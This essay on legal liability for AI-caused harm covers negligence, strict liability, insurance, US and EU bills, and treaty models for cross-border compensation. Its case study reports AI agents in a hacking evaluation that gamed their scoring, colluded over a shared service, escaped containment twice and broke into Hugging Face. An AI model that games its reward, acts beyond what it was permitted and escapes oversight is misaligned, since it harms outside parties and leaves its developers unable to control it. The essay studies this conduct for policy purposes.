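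The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss assign payment mainly to operators. The main exception to this approach is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. Governments did nearly all the launching at the time, so they were accepting liability mostly for their own rockets.

States are much less willing to insure a private company's accidents. The cost has no obvious limit, and taxpayers would bear it while shareholders kept the profits. Countries that host foreign companies also fear having to pay for dangers they cannot control.

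There is still a good argument for some state liability for AI accidents. A government that allows a company to build a frontier model gains taxes, jobs and perhaps military power, while people abroad share the risk without a vote. If the government had to pay for accidents, it would have a stronger reason to supervise the company. Victims would not have to prove what foreign officials should have known. But the countries with the most AI companies would face the largest bills, so they have the least reason to agree. They might more readily accept a capped duty to pay only what the company and its insurers could not.

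## When a developer or operator must pay for harm

Victims of an AI accident will usually find it easier to sue a company than a foreign state. Whether they win depends on the legal ground for the claim, even if the company admits what its system did. OpenAI, for example, admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the online library of AI models.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

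OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent in the test, ExploitGym, gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the agents in a supposedly sealed environment, without the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the agents' full ability. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

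Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents that received one looked for a way to cheat. They exchanged messages through a shared internal service for installing software, and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

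The agents had quickly found a way to work out the hidden text without solving their tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the text and passed without breaking into anything.

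| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test. They decide that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service. They shut it down and block the flaws they know about. |
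| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |

It took nine days from the start of the intrusion to identify the attacker. The American law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events without learning whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents after finding Hugging Face passwords in their files.

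The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and took passwords and a limited amount of other data, including some users' private files. OpenAI's account of the intrusion gives no monetary figure for the damage.

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free access to its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from what they published. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the account of the warnings OpenAI missed is its own. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

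### Four grounds for a claim

Suppose the cleanup cost Hugging Face $10 million and it sued OpenAI in an American court, though in July Weil saw no sign that Hugging Face wanted to sue. Hugging Face could try four legal grounds.

| Ground | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI took less than reasonable care, and this caused the loss | What reasonable care required |
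| Defective product | OpenAI supplied a product with a defect that caused the loss | OpenAI had not supplied the main model to anybody |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a legal wrong while doing the job | An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity stays dangerous despite reasonable care, and that danger caused the loss | The rule developed for physical harm |

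**Negligence.** In July, Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had acted unreasonably in weakening the safeguards. He was not sure it would succeed, because a company has good reasons to find out what its models can do. OpenAI's August report gave Hugging Face a better argument. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were getting out. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

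OpenAI could answer that it blocked every flaw it knew about before restarting, and that the agents then found a new one. It concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It could also argue that other laboratories ran similar tests in similar ways, but that defence would be weak in the United States. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still held the owner responsible because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

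The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later turned the idea into a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose that keeping the tests shut for two more weeks would have cost OpenAI $500,000 and lowered the chance of a $10 million intrusion from 10% to 2%. The precaution would have saved an expected

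0.08 × $10 million = $800,000,

so restarting was careless. If the delay would only have lowered the chance to 7%, the expected saving falls to $300,000 and restarting was reasonable. Nobody knows the real percentages, and each side would hire experts to defend its own.

Hugging Face might prove carelessness and still recover little. In negligence cases, many American courts refuse to compensate a financial loss if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and it is unclear whether copied files count as damaged property. A court could also reduce the award because the agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. If it held Hugging Face 20% to blame, the $10 million would usually become $8 million.

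**Defective product.** A manufacturer must generally pay for injuries from a defective product even if the victim cannot show which employee was careless. American courts have begun to apply this rule to AI. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright. But product liability applies to companies that put a product on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release its research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but with safeguards that the test version lacked. The rules on purely financial loss would also be an obstacle.

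**Employer's liability.** If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to do better on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have to pay, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. Weil explains that this rule does not cover an AI agent, because the employer pays for a wrong the employee committed, and the law does not treat an AI system as capable of committing one. Dickinson Wright adds that an influential restatement of American law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. OpenAI therefore could not blame its agents, but Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI had used them carelessly.

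A legislature could extend the rule to AI, but courts would then have to decide which acts are part of an agent's job. Weil gives the example of a nightclub bouncer: the club must pay if he throws somebody out too roughly, but not if he leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. Weil considers what OpenAI's agents did part of their job because they were pursuing a high score, as OpenAI had asked. METR's findings make this less clear. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their assignment. The rule would also excuse a developer whose model had picked up a goal of its own in training, which is the failure that worries safety researchers most.

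**Abnormally dangerous activity.** Companies that blast with explosives must pay for the harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. American courts generally ask whether an activity is uncommon and creates a serious risk of physical harm that reasonable care cannot remove. Letting hundreds of agents practise hacking without filters is certainly uncommon. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants courts to apply the rule to AI but accepts that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and damaged property, not stolen data. The claim would be much stronger if the agents had shut down a hospital.

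Negligence is probably Hugging Face's best ground for a claim because of the dates in OpenAI's own report. Most victims of an AI accident will not have a report like this.

A victim might also sue under hacking laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows suits over losses of at least $5,000, but only if the intruder acted intentionally. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under a similar California law and the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI is contesting the suit. A private claimant under these state laws generally has to show a loss of its own, which would be easier for Hugging Face than for a campaign group.

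### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil thinks the developer of a frontier model should pay for the harm the model does even if nobody can prove carelessness. He thinks so because serious risk remains after a developer has taken care, nobody can yet specify what reasonable care is, and the developer holds the evidence and is best placed to reduce the risk.

As an example of the remaining risk, Weil points out that OpenAI had written rules against this conduct, trained its models to follow them and restricted their network access. The August report weakens the example, because an accident after several warnings looks more like ordinary carelessness. Other companies' accidents are also ambiguous. According to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Associated Press, 2026), Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during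 tests, and Google has made a similar disclosure. So many failures suggest that agents are hard to contain, but Meta blamed a "misconfiguration", a mistake that care can prevent. The best evidence for Weil's argument is that OpenAI's agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart.

His claim about reasonable care has held up better. Experts at the cybersecurity research firm IANS said the August report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt, according to the firm's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful about negligence, arguing that courts can already use voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, to decide what a reasonable developer would do. Courts developed standards of care for cars and surgery in this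 way, but it took decades and thousands of cases, and a frontier model may be obsolete before the first lawsuit about it reaches trial.

Strict liability solves only part of the evidence problem. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove carelessness from OpenAI's internal messages, but it would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents were the intruders, which it had failed to discover on its own. A rule that made developers keep logs and hand them over would help victims prove both carelessness and who the intruder was.

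OpenAI could reduce the risk because it decided how to train the models, where to run them and when to restart. Under strict liability, a developer that could prevent the same harm with $1 million of better containment or $5 million of extra training would choose the containment, and no court would have to decide which was reasonable. The developer would also have a reason to run fewer dangerous tests. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, leaving strangers to bear the cost.

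The argument is strongest for tests like ExploitGym, where a developer deliberately switches off safeguards and outsiders have no chance to protect themselves. It is weaker when a business buys an agent and gives it the company's passwords, because the business may be able to prevent an accident more cheaply than the developer. Weil's preferred rule allows for this by making the developer pay for conduct that would be wrongful in a human, unless a user or a company that modified the model intended the conduct or was careless. By July 2026, legislators in Rhode Island and New York had introduced bills based on that principle.

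### Misuse by others and lost innovation

Developers can reasonably object to paying for what criminals do with their models. According to the Associated Press, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the government cannot punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. He was talking about prosecution, but his argument has some force for compensation too, since a carmaker doesn't have to compensate the victims of a bank robber who escapes in one of its cars.

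Weil's rule would place the loss on the criminal, who is unlikely to be able to pay. A victim could still accuse the developer of negligence for releasing a model whose safeguards were easy to remove. Nuclear law is stricter. Kierans and colleagues note that an operator remains liable for harm by third parties if it failed to take adequate security measures. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay if a thief caused harm with weights the developer had guarded badly, but not if a hostile intelligence service had defeated excellent security.

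Others worry that liability will deter useful work. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue AI companies for harm from their products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley denies this, and his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* promises accountability "without stifling innovation".

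Neither gives numbers, but the worry makes economic sense. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm but keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause an expected $500 million in harm. If the developer kept 2% of the benefits, the share that William Nordhaus estimated for American innovators, it would earn $200 million. Strict liability would then stop it from building a model whose benefits far exceed its harm.

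A reasonable reply is that governments can support useful models with research grants or tax relief, which spread the cost across all taxpayers. Without strict liability, the cost falls on whichever port or hospital the agent attacks. Leading AI companies also keep a much larger share of the value of their subscription products than a typical inventor keeps of an invention's value, although probably well under half. The objection applies better to medical research models than to a private test of hacking ability.

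### Harm too large to pay for

No rule can make a company pay more than it has. Take a developer worth $1 billion that is about to run a test with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

But the most the company can lose is $1 billion, so its expected payment is at most

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million.

If a $20 million containment system would remove the risk entirely, society would gain $80 million on balance from installing it, but the company would lose $19 million. Strict liability therefore gives the company almost no reason to install the system, and a negligence rule gives it no more reason. A rich company could deliberately put itself in the same position by moving its riskiest tests to a small subsidiary.

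Weil's first remedy is compulsory liability insurance. Suppose the law required the developer to carry $20 billion of cover. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $20 million for this test, and nothing if the containment system was in place. Spending $20 million on the system would then save the company $21 million, so the company would install it. Weil wants the requirement to begin when a company first uses a model internally, or even earlier, because the Hugging Face intrusion involved a model that no customer had used.

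Insurers need to estimate the risk, however, and they have little experience of AI disasters. They also dislike risks that produce thousands of claims at once. A flaw in a widely used model could cause accidents for all of its operators in the same week, whereas one car accident doesn't make another more likely. Some harm will therefore remain uninsured. In the example, $79 billion of harm remains uncompensated after the insurer and the company have paid everything they can, which is an expected loss of $79 million.

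For that remainder, Weil proposes extra damages after near misses. A company whose agents escape and do little harm would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages, a sum above the victim's loss that is meant to punish and deter. The sum would reflect the disaster that the same conduct could have caused. If such a test has a 1-in-10 chance of ending in a small accident, the court would have to add

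$79 million ÷ 0.1 = $790 million

to the compensation each time. The company's expected payments would then equal the expected harm.

| Payment | Amount | Chance | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own money after a disaster | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| Insurance after a disaster | $20 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $20 million |
| Extra damages after a near miss | $790 million | 1 in 10 | $79 million |
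| Total | | | $100 million |

The arithmetic is correct, but American law makes the last payment very difficult to impose. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $790 million is 79 times Hugging Face's assumed loss. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would be most of the victims of a disaster. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so a careful developer would escape them. A statutory fine would avoid some of these limits.

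Near-miss damages also have practical problems. They would need to be much lower for companies that reported promptly, because otherwise developers would hide their accidents. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Compulsory insurance is the better place to start.

### European law

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

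Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. A patient injured when a commercially available agent disabled a hospital ventilator would have a much better chance. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, the patient could sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

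The directive also exempts a manufacturer from paying if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has chosen to remove this defence. Developers of frontier models will often raise it, and Weil's premise that serious risk remains after all reasonable precautions would then help them.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would still have required fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Companies could also have brought claims. Kierans and colleagues report that the proposal had failed by early 2025, when the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business attacked by an AI agent therefore relies mainly on its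 own country's negligence law.

### American bills

The United States had no federal law on liability for AI agents in early November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright. The two bills described below will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), as introduced on 29 September 2025, has separate parts on the liability of developers and deployers. The passage that Reason quotes makes a developer liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is a negligence standard, although the bill's sponsors describe it as treating AI as a product.

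Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. At a hearing on rogue agents the day before, Hawley had said that companies should pay for faulty AI as they do for other faulty products. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's terms. An operator would break federal hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

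*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) calls Hawley's position strict liability, but liability under the bill depends on whether the developer had reasonable safeguards, so the developer could still argue that it had been careful. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be about the containment and the restart on 7 July, as in a negligence claim. The bill would add a federal right to sue and possible prison sentences. Prison is a strong deterrent for executives who cannot be made to pay $100 billion, but it is a harsh penalty for breaking a standard that has not yet been written.

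The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has drafted two model bills for state legislatures. A model bill has no legal force until a state enacts it. One of the two, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, comes closest to Weil's proposal. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

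Hugging Face would get nothing under the bill because its loss was far too small. If one developer's agents did $40 million of damage to each of 30 companies within the bill's 12-month period, the total would be $1.2 billion and the harm would count as catastrophic. But the first victim could not tell whether it had a claim until the total passed $1 billion.

The bill would make every frontier developer that contributed to a model liable for the whole loss, and let the one that pays recover a share from the others. A company that publishes its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those that other people caused with modified copies. Operators, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users would owe nothing under the bill, although they could still be liable under other laws. This exemption protects small firms, but it also protects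 a large operator that gave an agent far too many passwords, unless the victim can prove negligence.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary for legislators, argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But the bill does not require insurance, and it applies mostly to disasters of $1 billion or more. A smaller developer could not pay for damage on that scale, so the incentive would weaken as the possible harm increased.

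The Future of Life Institute's other draft, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such threshold. It defines a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless somebody else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. A court deciding whether the model was defective would consider how well it had been tested, whether people could really have stopped it in time, and how the developer responded to reports of harm. Developers would have to keep their records for six years after release or deployment. If a developer could not produce its records, the court could assume they would have counted against it.

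That last rule addresses Weil's point about evidence without making developers pay for every accident. It would help a small business with a $50,000 loss, which the catastrophic harm bill would not cover. It might not have helped Hugging Face, because the draft keeps the basic rules of each state's product law, which generally concern products that somebody supplied to others.

### Contracts that pass the loss to customers

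Developers can also use contracts to decide who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A clinic that bought an agent on such terms and lost its own patient records because of a flaw in the model might have no claim against the developer.

The terms bind only the parties that agreed to them, so if the clinic's agent broke into a port's computer systems, the port could still sue the developer. But some contracts contain an indemnity, a promise by the customer to reimburse the developer for claims by others. If the port won $30 million from the developer, the developer could demand that sum from the clinic. A clinic worth $2 million would go bankrupt, and the developer would still have to pay the other $28 million. A large hospital group could reimburse the full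 amount, which would leave the developer with little financial reason to fix the flaw.

Indemnities make sense when the customer caused the accident, for example by giving the agent an administrator's password that it did not need. They make much less sense for a fault in the weights, which the customer cannot see or repair. Both of the Future of Life Institute's drafts would make indemnities unenforceable for liability under those bills. The EU's Product Liability Directive forbids companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person, but generally lets them divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

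The institute's drafts make indemnity clauses unenforceable only in the courts of the state that passes the law, so a developer could write its contracts under another state's law and sue its customers there.

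## How victims in other countries could be compensated

At the AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said when asked that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to the Mexican newspaper Noroeste. But no treaty on AI gives such a bank a claim, so it would have to rely on the ordinary courts.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and moves $20 million out of a bank in Bridgetown, Barbados, and nobody can get the money back. The laboratory that ran the test has no office, staff or property there.

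### The bank's claim

The bank would probably sue at home. In the common-law tradition, which Barbados shares with England, courts can usually hear a claim against a foreign company if the damage occurred locally. If the laboratory ignored the claim, the judge could decide the case in its absence.

The judge would then have to choose which country's law to apply. Courts often use the law of the place where the wrong happened, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists this rule among the difficulties of cross-border AI claims. The laboratory's engineers set up the test in California, the agent may have run on servers in Norway, and the money left an account in Bridgetown. Barbadian law is the most likely choice, because the bank suffered its loss there.

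Barbadian judges often follow English decisions, though they do not have to. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British government-backed group of lawyers, has concluded that English negligence law can deal with harm from AI. The taskforce thinks a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger", and a hacking test fits that description quite well. It also expects evidence and causation to be central to such disputes.

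The evidence is in the AI laboratory's logs. American federal law lets a judge order a company to hand over documents for use in a foreign trial, but a foreign bank that was attacked must first know which company to name. Even Hugging Face, an AI company, could not identify its attacker, and many victims would have less help. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

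If the bank identified the laboratory and won its case in Barbados, it would need a Californian court to enforce the judgment, because the laboratory's assets are in California. Californian courts generally enforce foreign judgments for money, but they can refuse if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. The Barbadian court would normally have jurisdiction if the laboratory had an office in Barbados, had accepted Barbadian courts in a contract, or defended the case on its merits. A laboratory with no such connection could stay away from the trial and argue afterwards that an accidental attack did not give the court jurisdiction over it. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) argues that technology companies rely on having no legal presence in some countries to escape compliance.

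The bank could avoid this problem by suing in California. It would get access to the laboratory's records and a judgment that needs no recognition abroad. But a negligence claim there could fail because the loss was purely financial. The laboratory could also ask the judge to dismiss the case because Barbados is the more convenient place to hear it.

In 1986 an American judge dismissed the Bhopal gas leak victims' claims against Union Carbide so that they could be heard in India, on condition that the company accept Indian jurisdiction. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had demanded. The Barbadian bank might not mind a dismissal on the same terms, since a laboratory that had accepted Barbadian jurisdiction could no longer resist the judgment by arguing that the court lacked it.

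In 2006 the International Law Commission completed principles on allocating the loss when hazardous activities cause harm across borders. Under these principles, the state where the activity takes place should ensure prompt and adequate compensation, make the operator liable without proof of fault, and require insurance or another financial guarantee. If that money runs out, the state should make sure that more is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to its courts as its own citizens.

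The 2006 principles would solve most of the bank's problems if they were binding, but they are recommendations, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, as Pemmaraju recalls. Like the Commission's articles on prevention, they concern physical consequences, so they may not cover money missing from an account.

### Oil spills

The treaties on oil spills have turned similar ideas into binding rules. IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), a guide from the intergovernmental organisation that compensates victims of tanker spills, explains that the registered owner of a tanker is liable even without fault. Victims cannot use the treaty to sue anyone else, and it bars claims altogether against the crew, the charterer and the ship's operator. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, victims know whom to sue and only one company needs insurance for the accident. Owners of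 all but the smallest tankers must carry that insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

Only the courts of the country that suffered the damage can hear the claim, and other member states must generally enforce the judgment. Equivalent rules for AI would let the Barbadian bank sue in Bridgetown and collect in California, if the United States had joined the treaty.

In return, the owner's liability has a ceiling that depends on the size of the ship. The treaties state it in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth about $1.33 in March 2025. For a tanker of 42,820 tons, the size of the *Prestige*, the present limit is

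4,510,000 + 631 × (42,820 − 5,000) ≈ 28.4 million SDR.

Two international funds can add to that sum. Each figure in the table includes the money from the rows above it.

| Source of money | Total available for one spill | In dollars, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and insurer | 28.4 million SDR | $37.7 million |
| 1992 Fund (122 member states) | 203 million SDR | $269.7 million |
| Supplementary Fund (33 of those states) | 750 million SDR | $997 million |

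Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay for the 1992 Fund. The Fund collects much of this money only after an accident. After the recent spill from the *Marine Honour*, it collected £30 million in a first round of charges, or about 2 pence a tonne. A refinery company that had received 10 million tonnes would have paid about £200,000.

The tanker *Prestige* began leaking off north-western Spain on 13 November 2002, then broke in two and sank. More than 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025) reports that Spain's Supreme Court put the losses at €1,439 million, including €554 million for purely environmental and moral damage, which the IOPC Funds do not cover. The international oil spill compensation treaties made only €171.5 million available, because their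 limits were lower then than they are now. Claimants were paid 15.22% of their recognised losses, so a fishing business with a recognised loss of €100,000 could expect €15,220. The treaties did not cover about €1.27 billion of the court's award, before interest.

Some small French claimants received a larger share, 30% of their recognised losses, because the French government agreed to be paid last.

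Spain tried to collect more from the ship's London insurer, which the Spanish courts had held liable for up to $1 billion. An English court refused to register the Spanish judgment because it conflicted with earlier English judgments (Cyprus Shipping News, *Prestige oil spill aftermath continues to linger*, 2023). Under those earlier judgments, the insurer owed Spain nothing because the shipowner had not paid Spain first. The court refused registration even though the EU's rules on enforcing judgments applied, and the Barbadian bank would have no such rules to rely on.

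Spain and France also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the private society that had inspected the ship and classed it as fit. An American appeal court rejected Spain's claim in 2012 for lack of evidence that the society had been reckless. In February 2025 a French court ruled that France and the Fund had brought their claims too late. Both appealed, partly over whether the treaty's six-year time limit applies to claims against inspectors. An AI treaty that relied on outside evaluators would have the same gap unless it specified whether victims could sue an evaluator that had approved a dangerous model.

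The system works better when the party responsible cannot be found. In February 2024 the *Gulfstream*, an oil barge, spilled its cargo off Tobago. Investigators could not establish who really owned it, and the tug that had been towing it later escaped from arrest. The Fund had still paid TT$44 million (about $6.5 million) in compensation by the end of 2025, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TT receives nearly 44m in compensation for 2024 Tobago oil spill*. A similar fund for AI could compensate the bank before anyone had traced the agent.

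### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear treaties also channel liability to one company, the operator of the reactor. The operator must pay without proof of fault, even after a terrorist attack. In western Europe there are three tiers of money, as Tran sets out:

- at least €700 million from the operator's insurance
- at least €500 million more from the state
- at least €300 million more from the member states together

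Taxpayers would therefore cover €800 million of the minimum €1.5 billion. The United States relies more on the industry. Each reactor's owner buys insurance, and if that is not enough, every owner in the country must contribute. Together, these sources would provide more than $10 billion.

A foreign victim of a nuclear accident must usually sue in the country where the accident happened, so that one court can divide limited money fairly among all the claims. Under that rule the Barbadian bank would have to sue in California, while the rule for oil spills would let it sue at home. The oil rule is better for AI, because an AI agent's victims are likely to be spread over many countries and the laboratory can afford to defend claims abroad. If claims exceeded the limit, one body would still have to divide the money, as the oil funds do now.

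Victims of the 1986 Chernobyl accident in other countries could not claim under the two nuclear liability treaties, because the Soviet Union had joined neither. British sheep farmers received compensation from their own government and nothing from Moscow. Until the late 1980s, there was also a gap between the treaties, one of which covered western Europe and the other the rest of the world. Tran notes that an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member of the other. Rival American and Chinese liability systems for AI could leave the same gap.

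### Objects from space

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state's strict liability has no cap. The victim's government presents the claim through diplomats, so the victim doesn't have to go to court. If the two governments cannot settle the claim within a year, either can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to that.

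On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Although nobody disputed that the satellite was Soviet, Canada recovered only half of its claim and little more than a fifth of its costs.

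If the same rule applied to AI, Barbados would present the bank's claim to the United States and would not need to prove that anybody had been careless. But the bank would depend on its government's willingness to pursue the claim. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants and relies on American tourists, so it might accept a poor settlement or drop a $20 million claim to protect something it valued more. The bank would avoid that risk if it could claim directly against the laboratory or a fund.

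### A liability treaty that few states joined

States have also written a liability treaty that has not entered into force. The 1999 Basel Protocol would make companies that export hazardous waste strictly liable for accidents in transit, and would pass that liability to the disposal company once it takes over the waste. The protocol needs 20 ratifications. 25 years later it had only about a dozen, mostly from developing countries and none from a large exporter of waste.

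Exporting countries had little to gain from the treaty, since their companies would pay more and most beneficiaries would be foreigners. Many thought their own laws were good enough. Companies would have needed insurance or another guarantee, which was hard to find for this kind of risk. Developing countries also had less to gain, because the treaty did not create the permanent compensation fund they had wanted.

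The oil treaties succeeded partly because coastal countries that import oil are also the likely victims of a spill. For AI, the division between countries looks more like the one for waste, where some countries create the risk and others are exposed to it. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, but every country has banks and ports that AI agents could harm. Unlike waste exporters, however, the United States and China have a reason to join a compensation treaty, because each has many targets for the other's agents.

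### Proposals for AI

Tran's analysis is the fullest attempt to apply these systems to cross-border harm from AI. It sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly somebody must respond. Private insurers can handle a chatbot that gives one customer false information, because the victim and the loss are clear. A nuclear accident needs state money as well as private insurance. A financial crash requires governments to act together within days, and slow damage such as pollution tends to get too little attention. Tran argues that AI can cause all four kinds of harm, so no single scheme will fit it.

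The analysis recommends combining strict liability, channelling, compensation funds and international risk-sharing, but deliberately does not propose a particular institution. Tran doubts that governments could agree on one while they are competing over AI. They would also have to decide what counts as an "AI incident". High insurance requirements might shut out companies from poorer countries.

Channelling is harder for AI than for a reactor, whose operator is usually a large company with one site to protect. Tran points out that the company running an AI system may be a start-up that cannot absorb a large loss. A treaty could instead channel claims to a frontier model's developer, which victims can find more easily and which can afford insurance. The developer could then recover the money from an operator that caused the accident. This would not work for a model with published weights,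 because the developer has no contract with the strangers who run copies. For such models, it would be better for a fund to pay victims first.

Other proposals are less detailed. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a compulsory insurance scheme for robots, with a fund for damage that no policy covered, but the Commission never proposed one. Tran cites a November 2025 Financial Times report in which Yoshua Bengio called for AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. During the Covid pandemic, international bodies set up a scheme that compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. Tran warns that collective funding was easier to justify for vaccines, because they benefit the public, than it would be for AI companies' accidents.

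The $3 billion fund that António Guterres promoted in Barbados would not compensate anyone, and the summit's closing declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

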